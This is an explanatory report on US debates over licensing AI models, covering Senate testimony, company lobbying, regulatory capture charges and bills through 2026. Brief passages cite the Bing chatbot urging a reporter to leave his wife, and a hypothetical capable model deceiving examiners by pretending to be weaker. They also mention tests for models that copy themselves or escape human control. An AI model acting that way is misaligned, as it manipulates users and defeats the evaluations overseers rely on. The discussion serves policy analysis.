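Microsoft's handling of its Bing chatbot helps explain why both groups distrusted the companies. In February 2023 the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Marcus expected Microsoft to withdraw it for a while, as companies had done with earlier systems that misbehaved. Microsoft didn't, and Marcus told the senators that this was why he turned from writing about technology to working on policy.

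Russell discussed the same conversation in his Senate testimony. Marcus was alarmed that a company had left a faulty product on the market, but Russell was alarmed that the product might have goals its maker had never chosen. He thought a language model that imitates human writing might also pick up human goals, such as persuading someone to marry it, and that nobody could find out which goals it had. Microsoft alone decided how to respond, and it limited conversations to five prompts.

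Russell was also unimpressed by the voluntary promises that leading AI companies made in July 2023. The companies listed several kinds of unacceptable behavior but promised only to "give significant attention" to them. Still, distrust better explains why people wanted outside oversight than why they wanted licenses. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute distrusted the companies too, but she predicted in The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* that licensing would let them carry on as before without facing real liability.

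Doubt about lawsuits also explains a little of the convergence on licensing. Marcus thought courts were too slow and the law too unclear, while catastrophic-risk advocates pointed out that no company could pay for the worst disasters. Both are reasons to act before harm occurs. But neither group wanted to give up on lawsuits. The pause letter called for liability, as did Marcus in his written answers to the senators. Regulators could also act before harm occurs by requiring an audit before release, without making companies get the government's permission.

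The burden of proof best explains why the two groups converged on licensing, because it distinguishes approval from most other forms of control. Russell noted that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. He wrote that in each case the provider must show that its product meets safety criteria before selling it, and if the provider can't, "so be it". Marcus wanted a safety case. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who signed the pause letter, complained that companies were deploying advanced systems "without even proving that they are safe".

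The burden of proof matters a great deal because outsiders knew little about the models. Marcus told the senators that he didn't know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and Russell testified that the internal workings of such models were largely impossible to understand. If nobody can show that a system is safe or dangerous, the side with the burden of proof loses. Licensing puts that burden on the developer, which helps critics whether they fear false medical advice or an engineered pandemic.

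This also helps explain why some reliability critics didn't support licensing. Shifting the burden achieves little if developers can avoid applying, or if the law drives out the competitors who would keep the big companies in check. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* raises both objections, predicting that training costs will fall until so many people can build powerful models that governments can't police them, and that licensing will meanwhile concentrate the industry in a few companies.

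### Why senators liked the idea

Senators regretted responding slowly to social media, which gave them a reason to act early on AI. Marcus agreed that the country had been too slow and said that many bad decisions had become permanent. Russell also connected social media to his fears about losing control of AI. He cited theoretical work and simulations suggesting that the algorithms that choose what people see, which are designed to maximize clicks, do so by changing users to make them more predictable. He thought this was harmful in itself and an early example of a machine pursuing the wrong goal.

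Regret over social media also led to proposals other than licensing. Senators Josh Hawley and Lindsey Graham concluded that people should be able to sue, and Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted researchers to see how the platforms' algorithms worked. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* questioned whether Congress could have foreseen the damage ten or twenty years earlier. If it could not, an early licensing office for social networks might have tested for the wrong things.

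Familiar comparisons supported licensing in particular. Graham mentioned nuclear plants, and Senator Peter Welch did so again near the end of the hearing, saying that nobody builds a reactor without a license and that AI should be no different. Sam Altman called this "a great analogy". Marcus responded that AI needed review both before and after deployment.

The FDA and nuclear comparisons place government approval at different stages. A nuclear plant needs approval before construction, when there is no working reactor to test, while the FDA approves a finished drug after trials. A senator who liked both comparisons had not yet decided whether a company should need permission to train a model or only to release it.

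### How much disagreement the word hid

A license can keep people out of an activity and set rules for those it lets in. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* finds both functions in the licensing of English pubs in the 16th century, when Parliament made license holders responsible for their customers' behavior. People who want to limit the number of companies building powerful AI care about restricting entry, while people who want better-behaved products care more about the rules for license holders.

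In practice, people used the word "licensing" even more loosely. In his written answers, Marcus used it for a way of tracing harm back to an AI system, and also for the copyright permission that companies should buy before training on an artist's work. Neither is government approval of a product. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a much broader regime, which would license the hardware for frontier AI, the creation of the models and their distribution. The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance*, a report on the May hearing, could therefore be right that Altman and Marcus both wanted licenses, even though they wanted them for different products.

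The two groups agreed in substance, because both kept asking for proof before release long after the hearing. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that companies share frontier models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but later a model would have to pass the review before deployment in the United States. The plan applies to highly capable models, whereas Marcus had focused on widely used ones. Marcus nevertheless wrote in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that he was "genuinely excited", though he still wanted testing to be mandatory, transparent and independent.

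### Six choices that separate the two versions

People within each group disagreed, so this comparison uses Marcus's plan for the reliability critics and the most common demands of the catastrophic-risk advocates.

| Design choice | Reliability critics, following Marcus | Catastrophic-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Releasing a product to a mass audience | Releasing a highly capable model, and in many plans training it, owning the hardware or running the company |
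| What triggers a review | The number of users | Computing power or dangerous abilities |
| What counts as evidence | A safety case about harm in ordinary use | Tests for dangerous abilities, plus safeguards and security against theft |
| Whether benefits count | Yes, they must outweigh the harms | Disputed, especially for the worst risks |
| Whether internal use counts | Mostly no, though small research deployments might need registration | Yes, in the stricter plans |
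| What happens after release | Audits, with power to recall the product | Monitoring and power to withdraw the model, often with limits on publishing its weights |

Understanding AI pointed out that a very capable system might deceive its examiners by pretending to be weaker and more harmless than it is. A drug cannot do this in a clinical trial. Catastrophic-risk advocates therefore have reason to ask for evidence that does not rely on the model's answers, such as proof that the company can shut the model down and protect it from theft.

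Misinformation is one of the harms reliability critics fear most. But the First Amendment makes it hard for the American government to restrict, according to Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado. Understanding AI concluded that courts would probably strike down any law that required a license to generate political speech. So an examiner could more easily refuse to license a model for helping people make weapons than for producing misleading campaign material.

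The groups also have different reasons to care about the size of a release. Marcus suggested that a company could try a system on a million or ten million people before offering it to 100 million, to find problems sooner. This works well for ordinary errors. If each user asks one question and one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a release to 100 million people produces 100,000 harmful answers, while a trial with one million produces 1,000.

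Trials are much less reassuring when a single user could do enormous damage. Suppose instead that one person in a million would use the model to attempt a mass killing. A release to 100 million users would almost certainly include at least one such person, and a release to one million would still have about a 63 percent chance of including one (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000). The smaller release prevents 99 percent of the harmful answers but lowers the chance of including a would-be killer by only a little over a third. Someone worried about catastrophe may therefore want the strictest review before even a limited release, or want the company to check users' identities.

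### A popular chatbot and a private model

A hypothetical chatbot gives medical advice to 100 million people. It is no more capable than many others and cannot help anyone make a weapon. This example excludes the FDA's existing powers over medical devices.

Marcus's version would require the company to make a safety case before offering the chatbot to so many people. He told the senators that medical misinformation needed "really tight regulation" and that he also worried about people using chatbots as therapists. Examiners would want to know how often the chatbot missed an emergency or invented a fact. Russell described a case in which ChatGPT summarized research on opioid side effects and cited four references, none of which supported its claims and one of which did not exist.

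The examiners would also need something to compare the chatbot with. For medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggested average clinicians, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). But many of the chatbot's users might otherwise have seen no clinician, so an examiner weighing benefits could approve a chatbot that was worse than a doctor if it was much better than the advice those users would have found elsewhere. The approval might exclude advice on drug doses or use by suicidal people, and auditors could review it again if the error rate rose.

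The same chatbot would not need a license aimed only at frontier models, despite its 100 million users, because it would fall below the computing threshold and have none of the listed dangerous abilities. Russell's broader plan would treat it differently, because he wanted to license AI providers generally and remove systems that defamed people. But he did not propose testing every chatbot's medical advice before release.

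A company could train an exceptionally capable model, let only 500 employees use it, and have no plans to sell it. The model might write software, help design its successor, and be able to get into other companies' computers.

If a company trained a model and used it only internally, Marcus's rule would not require a safety review, because the company would not be releasing anything to the public. Under the stricter catastrophic-risk plans, the company would need permission before training the model. It would have to describe how much computing power it planned to use and how it would protect the model from theft. After training, it would test whether the model could copy itself, break into computers or help design a pathogen. Bengio would also require the employees who handled the model to have permission. Officials could order the company to stop using the model even if no customer had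 complained or knew it existed.

Some catastrophic-risk proposals would not cover this model either. Dario Amodei's tests, for example, applied only before public release. The joint letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute would probably cover the chatbot, but it explicitly mentions permission only for deployment, so it might not cover the private model. The 2026 declaration comes closer to covering both products, since it calls for tests on chatbots and an earlier review of highly autonomous systems.

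If the company later put its private model into the medical chatbot, the model would need to pass both kinds of review, because it could pass one and still fail the other. The medical review would check whether it might recommend a fatal dose, and the other would check whether it could help with a weapon, for example by explaining how to make a virus more dangerous.

### What one law could combine

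One law could use both triggers, requiring a review when a product was about to reach a set number of people or when a model crossed a capability threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal's September 2023 framework combined general-purpose models with high-risk uses in this way. A single law could also send medical questions to one set of examiners and weapons questions to another, much as the FDA reviews both a drug's safety and its effectiveness. Both groups wanted monitoring after release and the power to withdraw a product, so those provisions would cause little conflict.

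The main practical conflict would be over the examiners' time. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models, so a familiar chatbot would be a lower priority for review however many people used it. With a small staff, the agency might have to delay the chatbot's review to investigate a frontier model, though more money would ease this conflict.

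Money would not settle whether private research should need permission. Marcus distinguished research, which he thought the country needed to keep pace with foreign rivals, from deployment on a massive scale. A training license removes that distinction for the models it covers. Lawmakers could limit the damage by setting a threshold high enough to exempt university laboratories and small companies, but they would still have to decide whether the largest developers could build a model without permission. A law that controlled only release would give companies a reason to keep their most dangerous models for themselves.

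Lawmakers must also choose between unrestricted publication of a model's weights and a reliable recall of that model, because a company cannot recall downloaded copies. They could allow publication of less capable models and forbid it for the most capable ones.

The hardest choice is whether great benefits can justify a small risk of catastrophe. A model might speed up cancer research and save many lives, but examiners might think it has a 1 percent chance of helping someone cause a pandemic. The developer could argue that the cures were worth the risk if the rule weighed benefits against harms, but a rule requiring safety beyond a reasonable doubt would force examiners to refuse the model, however many patients it might save. Lawmakers could let examiners weigh benefits only when the risk of catastrophe is below a maximum. They would then have to choose that maximum and decide what to do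 when nobody could estimate a model's risk well enough to tell whether it was low enough.

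## Why did AI companies ask for licenses, and was it an attempt to capture the regulator?

OpenAI and Microsoft called for licensing in May 2023, saying that some AI models could become too dangerous to leave to companies' own judgment. Critics thought large companies wanted to keep rivals out and shape the rules for themselves, which would be a form of regulatory capture. Neither explanation fully accounts for what the companies did afterwards. OpenAI supported strict rules for models it had not built yet but resisted them for the models it was selling, and by 2025 it opposed government approval. Anthropic moved the other way, supporting disclosure laws in 2025 and then asking in 2026 for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's own.

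### What OpenAI and Microsoft proposed

Six days after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and they expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test models against safety standards and limit how widely a company deployed them. Companies could start following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. The leading developers might also agree to limit how much their models improved each year.

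Below the threshold, the three wanted no "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. The plan would therefore have exempted everything OpenAI was selling. It could have come from concern mainly about future AI, or from a wish to keep selling current products undisturbed.

Microsoft set out a more detailed scheme three days later in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It endorsed Altman's call and supported a new regulator. Existing law would cover most applications, so a bank that used AI to approve mortgages would still have to obey anti-discrimination laws. Developers of "highly capable" models would need a license to build or deploy them. They would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, look for dangerous or surprising abilities, and have both their own staff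 and outside experts test the models. Microsoft admitted that, despite rigorous testing, it had sometimes learned the full extent of a model's abilities only through controlled releases to users.

Microsoft also wanted the government to license the data centers that run such models. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards and, in sensitive cases, check who their customers were, as banks do.

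Microsoft had a direct interest in both kinds of license. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4. It also ran one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it would find it easier than a newcomer to qualify to run a licensed data center. Microsoft pointed out that developers could choose among several licensed data centers or qualify to run their own. It also offered to help governments decide which models should need a license and what an applicant should have to prove.

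In September 2023, Microsoft's president told senators that the company supported the licensing regime in Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's framework, though many important details remained to be worked out (Smith, 2023, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*).

### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

OpenAI had already tried to influence the EU's AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom-of-information requests to find out what the company had told European officials. In September 2022, OpenAI sent them a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. The draft Act placed strict requirements on high-risk systems, including human oversight.

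One proposed amendment would have counted a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop it and rely on labels instead. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. OpenAI also asked for permission to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment, which is reasonable if a company has just discovered a dangerous flaw.

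Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought the company was contradicting itself. He said it asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when anyone suggested making those measures a legal minimum.

OpenAI's positions in Brussels and Washington conflict less than they seem to. The company sent the paper eight months before Altman testified, and the paper was about high-risk status, not licenses. In both places, OpenAI wanted light rules for existing models. Still, in May 2023, the same month he asked for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

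### Altman's answer in 2025

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to another Senate committee. Its chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be in the race with China to follow Europe and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether a federal standards institute needed to set standards for AI. Three said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

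Cruz's question was loaded, and a European-style law would cover far more systems than the license Altman had proposed in 2023. Tech Brew (2025) nevertheless described Altman's answer as a different message from his earlier one, and noted that another party was now in power. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, also thought Altman had switched positions. Senators had mostly discussed how to rein in AI under President Biden, but under President Trump they discussed how to build more of it. thezvi's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

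By September 2026, Altman was again speaking well of government review, as long as it was voluntary. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's Astra model "a productive process" and expected such reviews to become more important. He said he had thought in 2023 that Congress would act, and suggested it had not because people struggled to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. He had raised a similar concern with Cruz's committee 16 months earlier.

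### Anthropic's move toward blocking releases

Dario Amodei asked the Senate in 2023 for mandatory tests before release, but Anthropic then became more cautious about legislation. It had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill that the governor vetoed. Amodei told KQED that the bill's tests were too rigid and would soon have been out of date. In 2025 the company backed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety protocols but not to get permission before releasing a model.

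In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 10, 2026), Amodei explained why he now wanted more than disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew quite what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary safety policy. He warned that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, the less important ones can take up 95 percent of the effort. Disclosure laws would provide evidence for writing better rules later.

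Amodei thought this evidence now existed. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted to base their regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. To guard against political favoritism, it could use this power only for those four risks.

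The airplane comparison makes the plan sound a little stricter than it is. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new design until the FAA certifies it. Amodei's outline requires testing, but officials can stop a model only if they find its risks unacceptable, so a regulator that hasn't decided might not delay a release. Anthropic published a draft bill with the essay to fill in such details.

Amodei also wanted the FDA to loosen its own rules. He expected AI to produce better drugs, and more of them than the agency could handle, and suggested that it prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and parts of clinical trials. He saw no conflict between asking for stricter rules on AI and asking for faster drug approval, because he thought regulation was lagging behind AI's dangers and holding back its medical benefits.

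According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the CEO's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. The next month, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, bringing its total support to $40 million. The company now called transparency alone "insufficient".

### Companies that did not ask for licenses

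Meta was the most prominent opponent. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that companies calling for controls on AI research wanted regulatory capture in the name of safety. Meta also had a commercial reason to object, because it published the weights of its Llama models and could not have met a requirement to recall them.

IBM argued against a new agency at the May 2023 hearing and wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI. That month, Google similarly recommended that existing regulators update their rules to cover AI. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers of every size, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still warning foreign ministers in September 2026 against messages based on fear.

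These companies make it hard to claim that "Big Tech" as a whole wanted licenses. Each side favored rules that suited its own business, and neither side's interests show whether licensing is a good idea.

### How a license could protect the largest companies

A license could favor large companies even if everyone who asked for it was sincere. The simplest reason is cost. Suppose that testing, security and legal work for a license cost $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $65 billion in August 2026, but 10 percent of the revenue of a rival with $500 million a year.

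Delay also hurts newcomers more. An established company can sell its old model while the regulator examines the new one, but a startup with a single product earns nothing until the review ends.

The large companies would probably influence the standards too. A new agency would know less about frontier models than the companies that build them, and would need their advice, which Microsoft had already offered. Engineers asked to describe good safety tests are likely to describe the ones they already run. A competitor with a different but equally safe method might then have to pay for tests designed around another company's model.

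A recall requirement would also shut out every model with public weights, however harmless. Startups that now build on free models would have to buy access from a licensed company that might compete with them.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made this case mainly as an argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He thought strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail or backfire, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways". He wanted a balance between defending society and "empowering society to defend itself". For example, a hospital's engineers could use a capable model to find flaws in their own network before criminals did. If only a few licensed companies had such models, the hospital would depend on those companies.

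Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, was much more suspicious of the companies' motives. In October 2023, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he said some large tech companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore spreading fear of human extinction. He called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he warned that this fear could lead to "burdensome licensing requirements".

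David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. He wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and held it "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting startups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

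At that point Anthropic was backing SB 53, which does not stop anyone from releasing a model, so the capture argument applied only weakly. Publishing a safety protocol is a burden, but a much smaller one than waiting for an examiner's approval.

Sacks had stronger grounds for criticism after Amodei's 2026 essay. In August, he compared Amodei's plan to the state offices that license drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, which he thought would handicap the United States against China. "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute," he wrote; "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." The investor Gavin Baker added that people he trusted had heard Amodei say that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. This claim is secondhand, and Anthropic's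 communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense", so it is poor evidence of the company's strategy.

### How supporters of regulation answer

Amodei's main reply was that the rules he supported exempted small companies. SB 53 exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also pointed out that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so it had no reason to hurt them. In August 2026 he said the company tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed frontier developers and helped their smaller competitors.

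An exemption for small developers answers the objection about cost for most startups. It does less for a company that has just outgrown it, which may be the rival the leaders have most reason to fear. In the example above, the company that would spend 10 percent of its revenue on a license is right at SB 53's limit. The exemption also would not help a startup that relied on a large developer's free models if that developer could no longer publish them. Amodei said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but allowing such models is hard to combine with a power to reverse a release.

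Another reply is that companies hoping to use regulation as a barrier would not keep fighting it. OpenAI lobbied to soften the European law and, like Meta, opposed SB 1047. In August 2025 its global affairs chief urged California's governor to avoid rules that might drive startups out of the state, which was the critics' own argument. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had tried to pressure supporters of SB 53 with legal threats. This is good evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted regulation of any kind, but weaker evidence against the idea that it wanted strict rules for others and light ones for itself.

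Lobbying to prevent rules can also be regulatory capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues apply the term broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, using it for industry interference and government complicity. By that standard, Altman's 2025 testimony deserves as much suspicion as his 2023 testimony.

Many people with no AI products to sell also supported licensing. Andrew Tutt proposed his agency in 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT came out. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wanted stricter licenses than OpenAI did. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the claim that safety talk was just a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists", meaning people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

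Licensing had independent supporters, which shows that companies did not invent it to protect themselves but doesn't explain why the companies supported it. The economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both backed bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors.

Kahn objected that the capture argument would apply to nearly every industry, since large companies can usually follow rules more easily. San Francisco restaurants face heavy regulation, and the city still has more than 3,000 of them. But drugmaking, with its expensive trials, is a closer comparison than restaurants. Kahn also noted that China already has some stricter AI rules than the United States, but his examples are about labeling, so they do not address Sacks's worry about queues.

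### Telling sincere support from strategy

Outsiders can't know what executives privately believe, but they can check whether a company supports regulation even when doing so hurts it. A company that only wants an advantage has little reason to back rules that restrain the products it already sells, to support a bill that might pass, or to keep supporting that bill when the government is hostile.

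| Date | Position | Would the rule have restrained the company's own products at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI opposed high-risk status for general-purpose models in Europe | Yes |
| May 2023 | OpenAI supported inspections and audits above a high threshold | No |
| May 2023 | Microsoft supported licenses for highly capable models and their data centers | Probably, depending on the threshold |
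| May 2025 | Altman opposed prior approval | Probably, depending on which models needed it |
| 2025 | Anthropic supported SB 53 | Only slightly |
| June 2026 | Anthropic supported mandatory tests and a power to block releases | Yes |

OpenAI does badly on this test. It supported a rule that would not have affected its products and opposed the ones likely to restrict them. Its support for licensing also faded once policymakers in Washington lost interest.

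The 2025 reversal is also hard to reconcile with the capture theory. If OpenAI had wanted a license mainly as a barrier to competitors, its reasons for wanting one should have been stronger by then. ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users to protect, and Altman told Cruz's committee that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". He opposed prior approval anyway. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI adjusted its position to the politics of the moment. Altman may also have sincerely concluded that competition with China had made the drawbacks of prior approval too great, and nothing in the record rules that out.

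Microsoft's support is hard to judge because it endorsed a framework rather than a finished bill. Endorsing a framework commits a company to little, and it can still oppose the details later.

Anthropic has a better claim to sincerity. It supported SB 53 when no other major AI company openly did, and a senior White House adviser attacked it in response. Its 2026 plan would also cover its own most valuable models. But supporting SB 53 required little sacrifice, since Anthropic itself said the law would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. By 2026 it also had the money, staff and testing experience to get through a review more easily than most rivals. It would show its sincerity more clearly if it defended an evaluator's power to block models even after the evaluator had blocked one of its own on evidence it disputed.

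Even a company that was sincere in asking for licenses could end up capturing the regulator, because the agency would depend on the company's expertise. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by funding the agency's own scientists, having outsiders write the tests, and limiting how soon officials could go to work for the companies they had examined.

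## Which bills would have required permission before release?

Members of both parties in Congress have proposed requiring AI developers to get federal permission, but none of their proposals had become law by early December 2026. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, has the clearest permission requirement. It would prohibit anyone from releasing an advanced model without approval. The text of a 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal only requires developers to cooperate with government testing, although news reports described it as an approval scheme.

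| Proposal | Sponsors | What would need permission | Who would decide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, September 2023 | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | An independent oversight body | Still a framework |
| Framework, April 2024 | Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I) | Release of frontier models | Left open | Led to a bill that December |
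| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | The same four and Hassan (D) | Deployment of frontier models | An office in the Commerce Department | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Nothing, but developers must take part in testing | Nobody; the Energy Department tests and reports | Waiting for a vote |
| National AI Charter framework, October 2026 | Jayapal (D) | AI companies, and release of high-risk systems | Congress or a new federal authority | Not yet a bill |
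| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Schiff (D) | Release of advanced models | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Just introduced |

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework four months after the hearing at which Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency. The one-page outline from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to get a license, and gives GPT-4 as an example. The requirement would have applied to OpenAI at once, although Altman had wanted existing models left out. Companies whose models are used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition would also need a license, which was closer to what reliability critics feared.

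To get a license, a company would have to register information about its models and run programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. These conditions concern the company's procedures more than its products. A licensed company would have to test each new model, but the framework sets no score that the model must reach and does not require the body to approve each release.

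Many of the other provisions came from the senators' arguments at the hearing. People harmed by AI could sue, as Hawley wanted, and Section 230 would not protect AI companies. State attorneys general might share in enforcement. The oversight body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture. The framework has no computing threshold or schedule of fines, so Congress would have had to settle both in a bill.

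Microsoft's president endorsed the licensing plan that month. Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal left the licensing requirement out of their next major bill on advanced AI.

### Licenses aimed at four kinds of attack

In April 2024, senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed a much narrower license, meant to stop AI from helping someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Their framework covered models trained with more than about 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or meant for a sensitive field such as bioengineering.

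A developer would have to notify the government before training such a model, protect it from theft, and get a license before releasing it. Like the Center for AI Policy's model bill, the framework used tiers. The license for a low-risk model might let the developer publish the weights, while the license for a riskier one might allow release only to customers the developer had vetted.

Examiners would consider only the safeguards against those four dangers. A chatbot that invented medical facts could therefore get a license easily if it would not help anyone build a weapon. The framework reflected catastrophic-risk advocates' fear of misuse but not their fear that humans would lose control of a model. The senators left open whether a new agency, an interagency body, or the Commerce or Energy Department should issue the licenses.

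The four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act on December 19, 2024. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for the same four dangers. It had almost no chance of passing, because that Congress ended two weeks later and its unfinished bills lapsed. Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate at the same time.

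### The 2025 bill required testing, not approval

When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025, several outlets described it as a form of premarket approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported fines for operating an AI tool "without government clearance". Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would have to submit information for "testing and approval". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* referred to "pre-market approvals".

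The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require less. A developer whose system took more than 10^26 operations to train would have to participate in a new Department of Energy evaluation program and give the department whatever it needed for the program, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting both requirements.

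The department would test the system and send the developer a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no standard for the system to meet and gives the department no power to reject it. If testers found that a model could help design a weapon, a company that had fully cooperated could still release it. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, summarized the bill more accurately than the news reports did, because it said developers would have to "submit product information" before deployment.

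The bill could work like an approval requirement because it does not define "participate" or give the department a deadline for finishing its tests. If the department decided that participating meant completing every test, a slow review could keep a model off the market. The bill also provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out, which makes slow reviews more likely. The same blog called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because developers would face penalties for withholding information, and predicted that it would grow into active regulation.

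The penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, or at least $365 million for a full year. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose nearly three-quarters of it. A very large company might choose to pay the minimum to keep a valuable model on sale, since $365 million is about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026. Biometric Update, however, thought the penalty was enough to hurt even the largest companies.

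The tests would mainly cover the dangers that catastrophic-risk advocates emphasize, including deception by the model, use as a weapon, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. They would also cover serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market. The definition of loss of control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this could cover a chatbot that ignored a request to keep its answer short, so the department would have to decide which failures mattered.

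Hawley and Blumenthal put off deciding on licensing until the tests had produced evidence. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, and the bill mentions nationalization as one of them. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

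This approach won support from people who wanted much stronger rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called the bill "a big step in the right direction", although the institute's leaders thought superintelligence should not be built at all. The post's main complaint about domestic oversight was that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The department could probably demand the weights of a model used only inside a company, since the duty to hand over materials does not depend on deployment, but the company would not have to tell the department that the model existed.

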